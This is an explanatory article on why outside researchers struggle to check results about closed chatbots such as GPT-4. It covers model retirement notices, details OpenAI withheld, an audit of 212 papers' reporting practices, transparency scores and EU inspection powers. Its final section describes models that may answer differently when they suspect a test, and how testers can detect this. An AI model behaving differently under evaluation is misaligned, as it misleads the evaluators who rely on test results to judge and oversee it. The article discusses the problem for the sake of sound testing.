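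OpenAI now gives more notice before retiring a model. It promises at least six months for generally available models and three for special variants, such as those tuned for chat, unless safety or legal concerns require faster action. It plans to shut down the first GPT-5 snapshot, dated 7 August 2025, on 11 December 2026, 16 months later. That is long enough for most studies, but other researchers may want to check a result years later.

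Shutdown notices can also be confusing. On OpenAI's forum, a user replying to *Deprecation notice* (2026) pointed out that one model listed for shutdown in October had already been shut down in March. The notice also listed the general name gpt-4-turbo without the dated snapshot it refers to.

Some model names are still reassigned to newer models. On 7 October 2026, OpenAI did this with the name "chat-latest", but this time it recorded the change in a public log. In July 2023, the software developer Simon Willison had doubted that GPT-4 was getting weaker and suggested that the lack of release notes might be the more important issue (Willison, 2023). A dated log partly addresses that complaint, because testers whose results suddenly change can check whether the model changed too.

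### What OpenAI withheld about GPT-4

Testers could use snapshots to find out what a model did, but often not why. OpenAI disclosed in its technical report that GPT-4 was a Transformer, the standard design for language models, trained first on public and licensed data and then on human feedback. The company withheld the model's size and other design details, the hardware, the amount of computation, how the dataset was built and the training method.

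OpenAI gave two reasons for withholding details, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that competition was the main one, and that safety would matter more as models became more capable. OpenAI also planned to share further technical details with outside parties who could advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

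These reasons are stronger for some details than for others. A training recipe could help a competitor, but a competitor seems to have less to gain from knowing which version ran on the web page on a given day, or whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter. Testers needed to know both.

Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong birth year for a little-known scientist. Its training text may have omitted the year, mentioned it once, or given the wrong year on several pages. The model may also have given the right year after pretraining and lost it during later training. These four causes call for different remedies. Outsiders could not search GPT-4's training text, which could have helped separate the first three, or compare GPT-4 with its pretrained version, which could have tested the fourth.

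The change in GPT-4's answers about primes remains unexplained for the same reason. Narayanan and Kapoor suggested that one version's later training may have included more questions about primes and the other's more about composites, which is plausible, but they couldn't check it. They also couldn't confirm that the March and June versions came from the same pretrained model, as they assumed when arguing that GPT-4's capabilities hadn't changed. The rumour that OpenAI had weakened GPT-4 to save money was equally hard to settle, because a cheaper model and a retrained one can give the same answers.

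Outside testers also couldn't tell how much of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 came from size, data or training, or how many test questions had leaked into the training data.

### What the papers left out

Researchers added to the problem by leaving out details they knew. Balloccu and colleagues audited 212 papers on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and recorded how many gave enough information for someone else to repeat the work. Of these papers, 70 were peer-reviewed and 142 were preprints, which researchers post before review.

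| What the paper did | Peer-reviewed | Preprints | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported the model version or the dates of testing | 29 | 33 | 62 (29%) |
| Published both the prompts and a working code or data repository | 34 | 72 | 106 (50%) |
| Made no comparison with an open model or another method | 30 | 71 | 101 (48%) |
| Made a comparison, but on different samples | 34 | 54 | 88 (42%) |

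Most papers (91%) published their prompts, but a prompt is of limited use without the chatbot's version, as the happy-number example shows. Peer review made some difference to whether papers reported the version, but almost none to whether they published prompts and code.

Only 23 of the 212 papers (11%) compared ChatGPT with another system on the same data. The most common fault was testing ChatGPT on a small sample, often of only 10 to 50 items, and the other system on the whole benchmark. Balloccu and colleagues estimate that with ten answers from each system, a gap must exceed 30 percentage points to be statistically significant, but the test they name, Fisher's exact test, requires at least 50. Some papers gave the size of the full benchmark at the start and mentioned the much smaller sample only in a footnote or an appendix.

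Balloccu and colleagues recommend that researchers report the model version, the dates and how they arrived at their prompts, publish the sampled data, and rerun every system on the same items. They also advise avoiding closed models where possible. This makes sense for a study of a general method, such as a new way to detect invented facts, because an open model stays available and others can inspect it. But researchers who want to know how reliable ChatGPT is have to test ChatGPT itself.

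### Access since 2023

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere launched in October 2023, scores how open AI developers are on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose their data sources and computing power. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition added indicators and companies, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but training data remained among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

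A few outside evaluators had deeper access even in 2023. The researchers who tested GPT-4's calibration on medical exam questions, for example, could see the probabilities it gave to its answers, which ordinary API users could not see. Such access still depends on the company's consent, and other researchers can't easily repeat the test.

In the European Union, a regulator no longer has to rely on that consent. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the market, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers belong to the Commission, so they don't directly help independent researchers check published scores.

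### Models that suspect a test

Even with better access, a model may respond differently in a test than in ordinary use, which is a newer problem. Signs of a test can't help a model recall a fact it never learned, but they could affect how often it declines to answer, how carefully it checks an answer or how much confidence it states, all of which matter for reliability. Testers can look for such effects by comparing test answers with answers from real conversations, as OpenAI did when it measured GPT-5's errors, but outsiders rarely have access to those conversations.
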